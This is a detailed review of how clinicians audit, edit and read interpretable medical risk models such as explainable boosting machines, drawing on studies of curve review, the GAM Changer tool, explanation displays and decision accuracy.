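The researchers had chosen eight of the model's 68 shape functions, four for single variables and four for pairs. Half agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For each function, the doctors read off the risk at one value and found a value that gave a stated risk. They also judged three to five yes/no statements, such as that a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. Finally, they decided whether to keep the function in the model.

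| Group | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly | Agreement on what to keep (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors with a research background (4) | 89% | 82% | 0.21 |
| Specialists (4) | 100% | 89% | −0.06 |
| Residents (4) | 84% | 78% | −0.12 |
| All twelve | 91% | 83% | 0.01 |

Most errors in reading values were slips, such as taking the number from the neighbouring bin. Hegselmann and colleagues regard this task as a very weak test of understanding. The 360 answers to the yes/no statements are more informative, but guessing alone would have scored 50%. If the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, their score of 83% means they knew the answer about two-thirds of the time. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain", the second-highest of seven levels, and the researchers warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the plots.

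The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that compares how often two reviewers disagree about the same item with how often two decisions picked at random from the whole study disagree. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of these two rates, so perfect agreement gives 1 and random decisions give about 0. With an alpha of 0.01, two doctors looking at the same function disagreed 99% as often as two randomly picked decisions. For comparison, *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.71 for ten clinicians on a different task, rating explanations of a black-box model.

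Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors disagreed because they applied different standards. Some kept many functions and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. The questionnaire asked "Would you include this risk function" without giving a rule for deciding, so the researchers had expected low agreement. Misreading the plots cannot be the main reason for the disagreement, because the specialists read every value correctly and still had an alpha below zero.

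The doctors also had less information than a real reviewer would. To keep the test simple, the researchers left out the histograms and error bars, so the doctors couldn't check whether a strange bump came from 5 patients or 500. But the researchers had also excluded some confusing functions, such as those based on the standard deviation of a coma score, which made the test easier than a real review. Only twelve doctors took part, all from one department, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

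### A team reviews a whole model

In the second study, *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, a team of three together reviewed every function in the Münster readmission model, which had 80 curves for single variables and 5 interaction terms. The team consisted of a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data systems, and the model's developer. The review took four hours.

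Before they started, the three agreed on four kinds of problem to look for. They found at least one in 33 of the 85 functions and removed 18. Some functions had more than one problem, so the columns below add up to more than these totals.

| Problem | Functions with the problem | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unequal care | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comes from how the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 | 2 |
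| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| Too hard to interpret | 17 | 10 | 7 |

The most useful finding involved partial thromboplastin time, a test of how many seconds blood takes to clot. The model gave a lower risk to patients whose longest time in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team traced this to the way the hospital used to run the test for heart surgery patients. The histograms had shown that the procedure changed in 2019, so the old pattern would not apply to future patients. The team removed all five curves based on this test.

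Other decisions depended on medical plausibility. The curve for haematocrit, the proportion of blood made up of red cells, raised the predicted risk between about 25% and 28.5% but lowered it on both sides of that range. Doctors would expect risk to rise steadily as haematocrit falls. The team also removed all five interaction terms because they were too hard to interpret, although they ranked as the model's five most important terms. Team members understood what each term's grid showed but not what it meant for a patient, because doctors rarely think about combinations such as age and the variability of blood acidity.

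None of the model's functions reproduced unequal care, but this is weak evidence that the model was fair. Automatic variable selection had excluded sex, for example, so there was no curve for it. The team acknowledges that this selection may also have removed variables that would have helped explain the remaining curves.

The team found it difficult to decide which functions to remove, because most had some questionable feature. They removed a function only if the problem was clear and affected many patients, so seven functions that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. The team members call this rule vague and expect another team to choose differently.

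They also noticed that they tended to come up with explanations for curves without clear evidence, as the data scientists in the earlier experiments did. When a curve was hard to interpret, they found it harder to justify removing it and were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something real. Reviewers can therefore end up keeping the curves they are least able to check.

### Did the review make the model more accurate?

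The Münster team concluded that its review had improved performance on patients kept out of training. The figures support this only in part.

| Version of the model | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves, before adding interaction terms | 0.681 ± 0.026 | 0.130 ± 0.021 |
| 85 functions, as reviewed | 0.646 ± 0.010 | 0.113 ± 0.018 |
| 67 curves, after the review | 0.680 ± 0.025 | 0.119 ± 0.020 |

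After the review, the AUC was 0.680, almost the same as the 80-curve model's 0.681. Adding the five interaction terms to make the 85-function model had lowered it to 0.646, so the review only reversed that drop. The precision-recall area, the team's main measure, was lower than the 80-curve model's. The error ranges overlap on both measures, so removing the other 13 functions may have helped slightly, harmed slightly or made no difference.

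The doctors still deserve some credit for removing the interaction terms. An automatic procedure had selected those terms because they performed well on the validation data, but they did badly on the final test. However, a rule against interaction terms would have had the same effect without four hours of discussion.

Accuracy also doesn't fully measure what a review achieves. Removing a term like the one for asthma in the pneumonia model can make the model safer even if it lowers the AUC. The Münster study did not measure whether keeping the removed curves would have harmed patients.

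### Redrawing part of a curve

The Münster team could only keep or remove a whole function. GAM Changer, a free tool that works with InterpretML, also lets users change part of a curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how physicians used it on two models. Nori and Caruana, two of InterpretML's creators, co-wrote the paper.

The user loads a trained model and a sample of patients into a web browser, opens a curve and draws a box around the part to change. A toolbar then offers several operations:

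- Moving the selected bins up or down by dragging them.
- Interpolating, which replaces the selected stretch with a straight slope between its two ends.
- Aligning, which gives all the selected bins the score of the one at the left or right edge.
- Making the stretch monotonic, so that it only rises or only falls.
- Deleting, which sets the selected scores to zero.

The monotonic option uses isotonic regression, which changes the curve as little as possible. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.40, and contain 100, 50 and 150 patients. To stop the curve from falling, the tool replaces the last two scores with their average, weighted by the number of patients, which is 0.475. This raises the score for the 150 patients in the third bin by 0.075 and lowers it for the 50 in the second by 0.225.

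As the user edits the model, the tool recalculates its accuracy and AUC, either for everyone in the sample or only for patients in the selected range. Another panel lists the variables on which the selected patients differ most from the rest. The tool saves each change with a timestamp and a note, and the user can undo any change.

In the pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. The group raised the predicted risk for these ages to match the ages just below. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, most of them women. The model now wrongly predicted death for two of the 28, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004.

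The second model used records from 26,564 children to predict which of them should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician edited it on a video call with three researchers. The model's risk curve for temperature had a peak near 96°F (35.6°C), although there is no physiological reason for the risk to be higher there than at 95°F. The physician smoothed out the peak and removed several dips at high temperatures, because a child with a dangerous fever in one of those ranges might not trigger an alert. The physician said that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer."

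The curve for breathing rate was nearly flat for children breathing 8 to 28 times a minute faster than normal for their age. The physician recognised this plateau as real, because many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common chest infection, breathe at these rates, and few of them need treatment for sepsis. Interpolating would have turned the plateau into a steady climb, so the group used the monotonic option, which removed small dips but kept the plateau.

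Some edits reflected a preference for one kind of error over another. The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where there were few patients and many readings were probably wrong. The physician raised it, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases. Wang and colleagues note that they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm. A hospital with different priorities would therefore need a different version of the model.

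Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists use the tool on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave the tool the highest score for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through InterpretML's own website, so they were probably inclined to like it. They disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five participants thought this made sense because such people have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to keep the curve consistent and the other to avoid penalising people without debt. Another wanted to ask a finance expert first.

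### Lost calibration

An edit can make the predicted probabilities less accurate without much effect on the AUC. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, and 10% of them die. An editor raises the curve by 0.50 in log-odds for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die. Their predicted risk becomes 15.5%, so the model now predicts 155 deaths among them. GAM Changer would not give a clear warning, because it reports accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC for this kind of model, but no measure of calibration.

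Adjusting the intercept afterwards would correct the total number of predicted deaths but spread the error across all patients. Predicted risk would still be too high for the 1,000 patients, at about 14.7%, and would drop to about 9.5% for the other 9,000, although nothing about them had changed.

Making a stretch monotonic keeps its patients' average contribution the same, as in the three-bin example, while aligning or dragging it upwards raises the average. Several of the sepsis edits raised scores, so that model in particular needs a calibration check.

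Sometimes the mismatch between predictions and records is deliberate, as when the group deleted the asthma effect from the pneumonia model. The edited model should predict more deaths among asthma patients than the records contain, and recalibrating it for those patients would restore the fault. But developers also can't use the records to confirm that the new predictions are right. Setting asthma's contribution to zero is a compromise, since the true value may well be positive.

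### Effects that survive in other variables

Correlated variables share an effect, so deleting one term may remove only part of it. Suppose a model lowers the log-odds by 0.20 for asthma patients who use an inhaler, with −0.12 from the asthma term and −0.08 from the inhaler term. If an editor deletes the asthma term, the model still lowers these patients' log-odds by 0.08.

Removing asthma from the data before training would usually be worse than editing the model afterwards, because the inhaler term could then absorb most of the effect. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) therefore recommends leaving suspect variables in during training, to "let model become as biased as it can be", and then deleting or editing their terms. *COVID-Net Biochem*, which presents a black-box system for predicting survival and kidney injury in COVID-19 patients, instead discarded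 markers that made no clinical sense and trained a new model.

Whether to retrain an EBM after deleting a term depends on the reason for the deletion. The Münster clotting test had become unreliable, so retraining without it and letting other variables make up for the missing information would be reasonable. With asthma, the recorded effect itself is dangerous, and retraining could let other variables reproduce it.

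The Münster team dealt with the clotting test thoroughly by removing every curve based on it. It is less clear how well they dealt with body temperature. They removed two of its four curves, both for the lowest temperature over some period, and kept the curves for the median and the trend. The software had fitted all four together, so the remaining two may make less sense on their own. Developers could check how much of the unwanted effect is left by comparing the model's average prediction for the patients concerned before and after the edit.

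### Real signals that look wrong

Reviewers can also delete a true pattern because it is unfamiliar. The breathing-rate plateau was kept because a physician happened to recognise it. Another reviewer might have deleted the link between a mother's height and shoulder dystocia. In Münster, the most common reason for removing a function was that nobody could interpret it, which justifies caution but doesn't show that the function was wrong.

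To settle these cases, reviewers need evidence from outside the plot, such as the laboratory's record of a changed test or treatment records that show who received extra care. A plausible explanation is not enough, and neither is accuracy on the hospital's own patients.

*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) describes a method meant to reduce editing by hand. It finds many additive models of nearly equal accuracy and lets experts choose among their curves. This protects accuracy on the available data, but it would not solve the asthma problem if all the accurate models contain the same pattern. Experts could also still disagree about which model to choose.

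### A defensible review procedure

The hospital should first decide what the model is for. Caruana points out that the original pneumonia model, including the low risk it predicts for people over 100, is good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care. The model needs correcting before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The hospital should also decide at this stage whether false alarms or missed cases are worse.

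Next, the reviewers need rules for removing or changing a term, written before they see the curves. The four problems the Münster team listed are a good start, but the team set no threshold for how serious a problem had to be. A stricter rule might, for example, require evidence that the problem has a cause that will not apply to future patients, and a change of at least two percentage points in predicted risk for at least 1% of patients. The reviewers should also decide in advance whether to keep terms that nobody can interpret.

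At least two clinicians should then judge each function separately, using histograms and error bars, before they discuss it. They should record their reasons and whether each is based on evidence or a guess. The doctors in the first Münster study worked separately but had no rules, while the reviewers in the second had rules but decided together, so nobody could measure their agreement. Neither study shows whether shared rules would improve agreement. A hospital can calculate alpha for its own reviewers. If alpha is close to zero, the final model depends heavily on who reviewed it.

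The developer should keep the original model and record every change, the reason for it and who approved it. GAM Changer does much of this automatically, and one of the data scientists thought the history would be useful to auditors. Mistakes are easy to make without such a record. The published account of the Münster review shows the curves for haematocrit and variation in carbon dioxide as removed, but its full list of functions does not mark them as removed.

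The last step is to test the edited model on patients whose data the developers used for neither training nor editing, preferably from a later period. GAM Changer accepts a separate set of patients, but in both medical examples the group loaded 5,000 patients from the training data. In *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the tool, the group acknowledges that almost any change to a fitted model will make it look worse on its training data. Performance on those patients is therefore a poor guide to whether an edit helped. The developer should compare the original and edited models on AUC and calibration, both overall and for the patients whose scores changed, and count how many patients would receive a different decision. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the sepsis model's performance in a large hospital, which would be a stronger test than these comparisons.

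When the hospital retrains the model, the curves change and earlier edits may no longer fit them. Hegselmann and colleagues suggest retraining and reviewing at regular intervals, perhaps monthly. At the second Münster team's pace, each full review of a model with 85 functions would take three people four hours, or twelve staff hours, before any testing.

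## What do clinicians want to see on the screen, and does it raise their trust?

After reviewing a model, a hospital must decide what doctors and nurses will see beside each prediction. In interviews, clinicians mostly ask whether the prediction makes sense for the patient and what they should do about it. Developers tend to assume that clinicians want to know how the model reached it. Most of this research used black-box models with post-hoc explanations, so the findings apply only partly to glass-box models.

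### Designing a screen in Zurich

For *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (2023), Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues followed the design of a warning system at the University Hospital in Zurich for over a year. The system is for patients in neurological intensive care who have had bleeding around the brain. It predicts whether, within 48 hours, they will develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to part of the brain.

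The team surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers, and conducted 11 interviews. The paper's total of 112 participants is the sum of these numbers, so it may count some people twice. The paper lists only four developers. Most of the evidence about the screen comes from seven clinicians who commented aloud on a prototype during their interviews.

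The model was a black box that averaged the outputs of two sets of decision trees. One set used information from admission, such as age and severity grades, and the other used repeated blood tests. For the patient in the prototype, the admission set gave a score of 0.91 and the blood-test set 0.72, for a combined risk score of 0.8. A bar chart showed the SHAP values of the admission data, and a coloured grid showed how the SHAP value of each blood test changed over time. Clinicians could also add timelines of raw measurements, such as heart rate.

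Before they saw the screen, the surveyed staff rated their intention to use the system at 6.37 out of 7. Interviewees were less enthusiastic, and Bienefeld and colleagues found three differences between what developers and clinicians expected from an explanation.

The developers added the SHAP values to help clinicians understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the result was clinically plausible. One senior doctor understood the bars for the admission data but had no use for the grid, saying, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know what had happened on a day when the predicted risk was high, such as whether the team had ordered a brain scan and whether the patient had developed ischaemia. That information was in the hospital's patient records, which the developers could not connect to the new screen.

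Developers and clinicians also trusted different sources. The developers relied on the data, because the model had selected the factors that predicted best, while the clinicians relied on what they observed in the patient. One clinician pointed out that the system could not see, hear or touch anyone. Losing the ability to move an arm may matter more than any blood test result, but the model had no such input. Another doctor suggested letting staff enter the results of their physical examinations.

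The developers hoped the model would discover new patterns, whereas the clinicians trusted patterns they knew from medical research. A junior doctor accepted the contribution of the severity grades but wondered whether that of white blood cells was just a random correlation. The doubt was reasonable, because the developers had only 143 patients and about 60 candidate variables. A senior doctor had the same doubt about creatinine but added that it would be a new marker if the model was right.

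An EBM would not have answered most of these complaints. Its bars look much like SHAP bars, and nobody in the interviews objected that the SHAP values were approximate. An EBM could have helped more before the system reached the ward, because reviewers could have examined the curve for white blood cells and decided whether to keep it.

Plausibility is also an imperfect test. If clinicians accept only predictions that agree with their existing beliefs, they can't learn much from the model. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a hospital sepsis-detection system whose developers had to delay its alerts until patients showed symptoms, because clinicians did not trust the alerts before then. The delay removes much of the benefit of an early warning.

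### What developers think will convince doctors

Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found a similar divide. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use the output in their normal work. Unlike the Zurich doctors, the Dutch clinicians valued new insights. Clinicians may welcome a new insight about a particular patient but distrust a new claim about a disease, though neither study tested this.

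The Dutch clinicians also largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, and reported little legal or organisational support for handling a system's errors. A better screen would solve only part of this problem, because a doctor may also need to know who checked the model and who is responsible if it is wrong.

*What is Interpretable?* (Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar, 2018) tested whether machine-learning experts can predict what will convince doctors. Fourteen doctors saw various combinations of information about a neural network that predicts whether people with heart failure will die within a year, and rated their confidence in the model. Thirty machine-learning experts guessed how an average doctor would respond.

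The experts expected doctors to be most confident after seeing everything except the training method, but the doctors gave higher ratings to four other combinations. The longest set of general information produced less confidence than some shorter ones. Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

The doctors became much more confident when they could change a patient's characteristics and watch the risk score change, but learning whether the patient had survived made little difference. This is worrying if it holds up, because survival is at least some evidence of whether the prediction was right, while the changing score shows only how the model responds to its inputs. An interactive display can therefore increase doctors' confidence without giving them any reason to think the model is accurate.

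### A screen built on an EBM

*The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (Wang, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype screen that displays an EBM's own terms. The screen is part of Baby Coming You Ready, a programme for pregnant women and new mothers in Aboriginal communities in Western Australia. The women answer questions on an iPad by choosing pictures, guided by recorded Aboriginal voices. The questions cover strengths as well as worries, but some midwives and managers still relied on single risk scores. The team wanted to show them more of each woman's situation.

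The EBM uses 20 answers to predict whether a mother will score 12 or more on a distress scale that runs from 5 to 25. One part of the screen ranks the questions by their importance across all mothers. Self-blame ranks first (0.70), followed by loneliness (0.44) and making her family proud (0.35).

Another part explains the prediction for one mother. Green bars mark the answers that lowered her predicted risk, and purple bars mark those that raised it. The screen also uses pictures from the programme. In the published example, the mother sleeps well, manages from day to day and hardly ever blames herself, so the bars for those answers are green. She needs help with housing, so that bar is purple. The model classifies her as low risk, but the purple bar could still prompt a midwife to ask about housing.

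The "generative AI" in the paper's title is a neural network that creates artificial patient records for training. It is not a language model and does not write explanations for the screen. The programme had usable data from only 288 mothers, so the team added one artificial record for each real one in the training data. This raised the F1 score from 0.752 to 0.817 but left the AUC almost unchanged (0.933 before, 0.934 after). The artificial records also changed the ranking of the questions somewhat, so what a midwife sees on the screen depends partly on them. The rankings with and without artificial records had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order.

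The team plans for the midwife to go through the bars with the mother and ask whether they match her experience. This would give her a chance to correct the model, which she wouldn't have if only the midwife saw the screen. But the screen also shows a risk category, which a busy midwife could use in the same way as the old scores.

The team reports no ratings from midwives or mothers, and leaves the effects on trust and care to later studies. Midwives would probably find the explanations plausible, because a mother who often blames herself is likely to score high on a distress scale. For the same reason, an experienced midwife may not learn much from the bars.

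### Bars, what-if scenarios and rules

Researchers have compared three common ways to explain a prediction. An attribution display shows how much each variable contributed, usually as bars. Both SHAP values and an EBM's contributions can be shown this way. A counterfactual display shows how some variables would have to differ for the prediction to change. A rule lists a few conditions that nearly always produce the prediction, whatever the patient's other values.

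In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) tested all three with 39 nurses and physicians. The explanations were post-hoc and described a neural network that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant reviewed five cases. Before seeing any explanation, they ranked the five findings they considered most important, and they could change the ranking after each explanation. The first three rows of the table show average agreement on a scale from −2 to +2, where +1 means "I agree somewhat".

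| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation increased my trust in the predictions | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| The explanation helped me understand the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of findings | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did best on every measure, but the differences were small. When participants rated each format again at the end, the differences in trust were no longer statistically significant. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them than before, whereas nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow fixed protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to change.

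The model classified all five patients as high risk, and a clinician on the research team had confirmed that they seemed to be. The explanations therefore increased trust in predictions that were probably reasonable. The study can't show whether explanations would also have increased trust in bad predictions.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared a glass-box model with a black-box model. Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and predictions of whether each patient needed hospital care. The glass-box model was a Bayesian network, which represents variables and the probabilities that connect them. The team explained the black-box model with SHAP and with a small decision tree fitted around each patient.

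The clinicians rated SHAP the easiest to understand and the most helpful for deciding what to do, and the Bayesian network last on both. A model can therefore be readable in principle and still confuse the people who have to read it. This result is weak evidence about EBMs, because their display is closer to the SHAP bars. The clinicians had also learned about all the displays from a recorded video, which may not have been enough to understand the network.

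Preferences depended partly on the clinician's specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable display in 72% of cases, while emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors already use. Clinicians often rated the same display differently, even when they looked at the same patient.

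Haas, Högemann and Thomas interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026). They showed each person the same patient case and a black-box model's prediction that the patient's heart failure would soon get worse. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP bars first among the explanations. Ten ranked the rule last, often because it used only two laboratory values and added nothing to what they already knew. The rule also gave a risk range of 67% to 100%, which one cardiologist said was too wide to decide which patient to see first.

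Even people who liked the SHAP bars wanted more information. Some asked for the normal range of each laboratory value, and others wanted to see how values had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little alone, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately. A hospital could add normal ranges and past values to an EBM's display without changing the model.

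### Little time to read

Clinicians in several of these studies wanted shorter explanations. In Zurich, a senior doctor said staff had to see within minutes whether a high score made sense, because these patients can deteriorate quickly. Seven of the German participants thought the table of what-if scenarios took too long to read. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 30 of 39 participants preferred to see only the most important variables.

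Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians as they worked through the cases. Both averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP display, between 20 and 30 on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on the decision tree. They were thinking aloud, so these times are approximate. A short reading time could mean either that the display was clear or that the reader skimmed it.

A display that shows only some of an EBM's contributions can lose the exactness that is the model's main advantage. Suppose a mortality model has an intercept of −2.48 and 67 curves, and the screen shows only the five largest contributions for a patient, which add up to +1.90. A doctor who added these to the intercept would get −0.58, or a risk of 36%. If the other 62 contributions add up to −0.52, the model's actual prediction is 25%. A sixth bar showing the sum of the other contributions could solve this, and the doctor could open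 it to see the details.

Eight of the German participants wanted to combine formats, and one suggested showing the SHAP bars first and letting users click through to the what-if scenarios. This would save time in routine cases. Doctors would also have the scenarios available when they are least certain what to do, which is when they might be most tempted to use them as treatment advice.

### When a what-if scenario looks like treatment advice

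A what-if scenario from Brown and colleagues shows how dangerous this could be. In it, a patient would no longer count as high risk with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less supplementary oxygen. The model links extra oxygen to high risk because sick patients need it. A clinician who took the scenario as advice would turn down the oxygen of a patient who might depend on it.

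The software had searched for the smallest number of measurements it could replace with another patient's to bring the predicted risk below a threshold. The resulting scenario describes a different, healthier patient. Because the software had not calculated the effect of any treatment, the scenario gives no information about how to make this patient healthier.

The German participants had similar problems with their what-if table. Six initially read its three alternative scenarios as one patient's results over time. Others noticed unrealistic values, such as a sodium level of 155, which one cardiologist called incompatible with life. That was an exaggeration, since the Boston intensive-care data include patients with higher levels, but nobody would aim for 155. The same cardiologist worried that another scenario, with a higher haemoglobin level, might lead someone to give an unnecessary blood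 transfusion.

At least one participant, a cardiologist with 30 years of experience, read the table as advice and said it showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk. The problem extends beyond what-if displays to SHAP bars, which another cardiologist said would influence decisions about medication doses. High ratings for how well an explanation supports action may therefore partly reflect a misunderstanding.

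The senior doctor in Zurich asked whether the predicted risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure in the brain. The model's inputs did not include mannitol, but they did include the concentration of particles in the blood, which mannitol raises. The score could therefore change after a dose even if the drug had not helped. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that changing inputs such as creatinine on the screen could mislead clinicians in the same way, because the model learned only correlations.

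An EBM's what-if scenarios would be just as misleading, because its curves also show only associations. Limiting the scenarios to things doctors can change would not be enough, since doctors can easily change a patient's oxygen. Keeping what-if tools for model review and training would be safer. One of the German cardiologists suggested using them to teach new users how the system responds.

### Does an explanation raise trust?

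Explanations raised clinicians' trust in AI systems in some studies but not in others. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) summarises Rosenbacke and colleagues' 2024 systematic review of ten studies. In five, clinicians trusted an AI system more when it came with explanations. Three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. These counts do not show how large the effects were or how reliable each study was.

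Hekler and Buettner distinguish trust, the confidence people have in a system, from trustworthiness, the properties, such as reliability, that justify that confidence. A clearer chart can increase trust without changing the model.

Researchers often ask clinicians which display they prefer, how well they understand it and how much they trust the model, but a high rating on one of these doesn't guarantee a high rating on the others. In the study by Haas and colleagues, seven of the 15 participants were at first confused about some part of the SHAP display, such as its units. Twelve ranked it first, so at least four people preferred a display they had not fully understood until someone explained it.

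People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. The data scientists who missed the planted faults in the census data rated their understanding highly. In the study by Brown and colleagues, participants who trusted clinical prediction models more at the start reported that the explanations were easier to understand, so their ratings may partly reflect their attitude to AI.

Clinicians' stated trust in AI may not match their behaviour. Two of the clinicians in Pavia were sceptical about AI, but each agreed with nine of the ten predictions they saw. The researchers had chosen five wrong predictions for every participant, so each sceptic must have accepted at least four of them. Together, the ten clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. The cases may have been difficult, and nobody reviewed them without explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations caused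 this over-reliance.

None of these measures shows whether patients receive better care. A doctor can like a display, understand it and trust the model, yet still make the same decision as before or a worse one. To find out whether the display helps, researchers have to compare the decisions of clinicians who see it with those of clinicians who see only the predicted risk.

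## Does showing the reasons improve clinicians' decisions?

Suppose that doctors decide correctly in 60% of cases when they see only the patient's record, 70% when they also see a model's prediction, and 72% when they see the reasons for the prediction as well. The full system raises their accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the reasons account for only 2 of them. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would report a 12-point gain, and readers might credit all of it to the reasons.

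Researchers comparing a glass-box model with a black-box model also need the two to be equally accurate. If doctors decide better with an EBM whose AUC is 0.87 than with a neural network whose AUC is 0.82, they may simply have received better predictions. Equal AUCs would not fully solve this, because two models can rank patients equally well overall but give the same patient different risk scores. The cleanest test of an EBM's transparency would use the same EBM for everyone and hide the bars from half the doctors. This would show whether the bars help, but not whether they help more than SHAP values shown with a black-box model.

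Doctors differ a lot in skill, so researchers often ask the same doctors to judge the same cases under each condition. The doctors may then do better the second time because they have practiced or remember the patients. Varying the order of the conditions between doctors helps balance these effects across the conditions.

### An interpretable network for brain recordings

The model closest to a glass box in these experiments classifies patterns in EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. Barnett, Guo and colleagues tested it with eight people in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022). Cynthia Rudin, the critic of black-box models, is one of the paper's senior authors.

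Doctors in intensive care use EEGs to look for seizures and for less clear-cut patterns that may also harm the brain. The model sorts 50-second recordings into six categories: seizures, four other patterns, and everything else. A neural network first turns each recording into 1,275 numbers. The model then measures how closely these numbers match those of stored recordings from patients, and combines the similarities into a score for each category. A doctor can see which stored recordings the new one resembles and how much each counted toward the scores.

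These last steps are readable, and the explanation matches them exactly, but the network that produces the 1,275 numbers is still a black box. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have to infer which qualities, such as the distance between peaks, make two recordings similar in the model's calculation.

The eight users included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, but no EEG experts. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model and once without. The researchers randomized which condition each user did first. With the model, users saw a similar stored recording and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six categories. Average accuracy was 47% without the model and 71% with it, and all eight users improved.

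This is a large gain, but everyone who saw the probabilities also saw the stored recording. Someone who knew little about EEGs could have improved a great deal just by choosing the category with the highest probability. The team also had a black-box model for the same task, but compared only the two models' accuracy, not their effect on users. The interpretable model was more accurate, so even a test with users could not have separated the benefit of better predictions from the benefit of interpretable ones.

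The test recordings were also easier than usual, because the team chose ones on which experts largely agreed. In the full dataset, two experts picked the same category only 52% of the time, so the right answer for an ordinary recording may be unclear.

Looking at similar recordings might also teach people to read EEGs, which a bar chart of probabilities probably would not. All seven users who answered a final survey felt their skills had improved after the stage with the model, and three felt this after the stage without it, but such self-ratings are unreliable.

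### AICare

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, call their system AICare interpretable, but its model is a black box. The model is a recurrent neural network that processes a patient's visits in sequence and uses an attention mechanism to give each test result a weight. The screen shows these weights as percentages, along with a curve of the patient's risk over time, a comparison with other patients, and a paragraph of advice written by a language model. Unlike SHAP values, the attention weights are part of the model's own calculation, but a doctor cannot add them up to get the predicted risk, as one could with an EBM's contributions.

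The study had 16 participants, mostly doctors, with a few nurses and trainees. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and estimated the risk that patients with kidney failure would die within a year. Three worked in obstetrics and estimated the risk of premature birth. Each person judged five cases with AICare and five with a plain summary of the patient's record. Some used AICare first, and others used the summary first. No one saw AICare's predictions without the explanations.

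Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight of the participants, all from the kidney department of one hospital. Each judged five cases without AICare and five with it. Together they got 25 of 40 right (62.5%) without it and 29 of 40 (72.5%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.619). The model alone was right in eight of the ten cases.

As a group, participants reported a lower workload and more confidence with AICare, and both differences were statistically significant. The study is too small to establish whether their decisions justified the extra confidence.

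### Predicting who will need a ventilator again

When doctors take a patient off a ventilator, they have to judge whether the patient can keep breathing without it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, tested whether GITO helps with this. GITO is a black-box neural network that predicts how a patient's measurements will change over the next six hours. A second network uses this forecast to estimate the risk. A post-hoc method then calculates how much each variable contributed, and a language model turns the results into a written explanation.

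Three senior doctors, three residents and three medical students judged 205 past patients with and without GITO. Their accuracy rose from 59.5% without it to 73.2% with it. GITO always gave them both the predicted risk and the explanation, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

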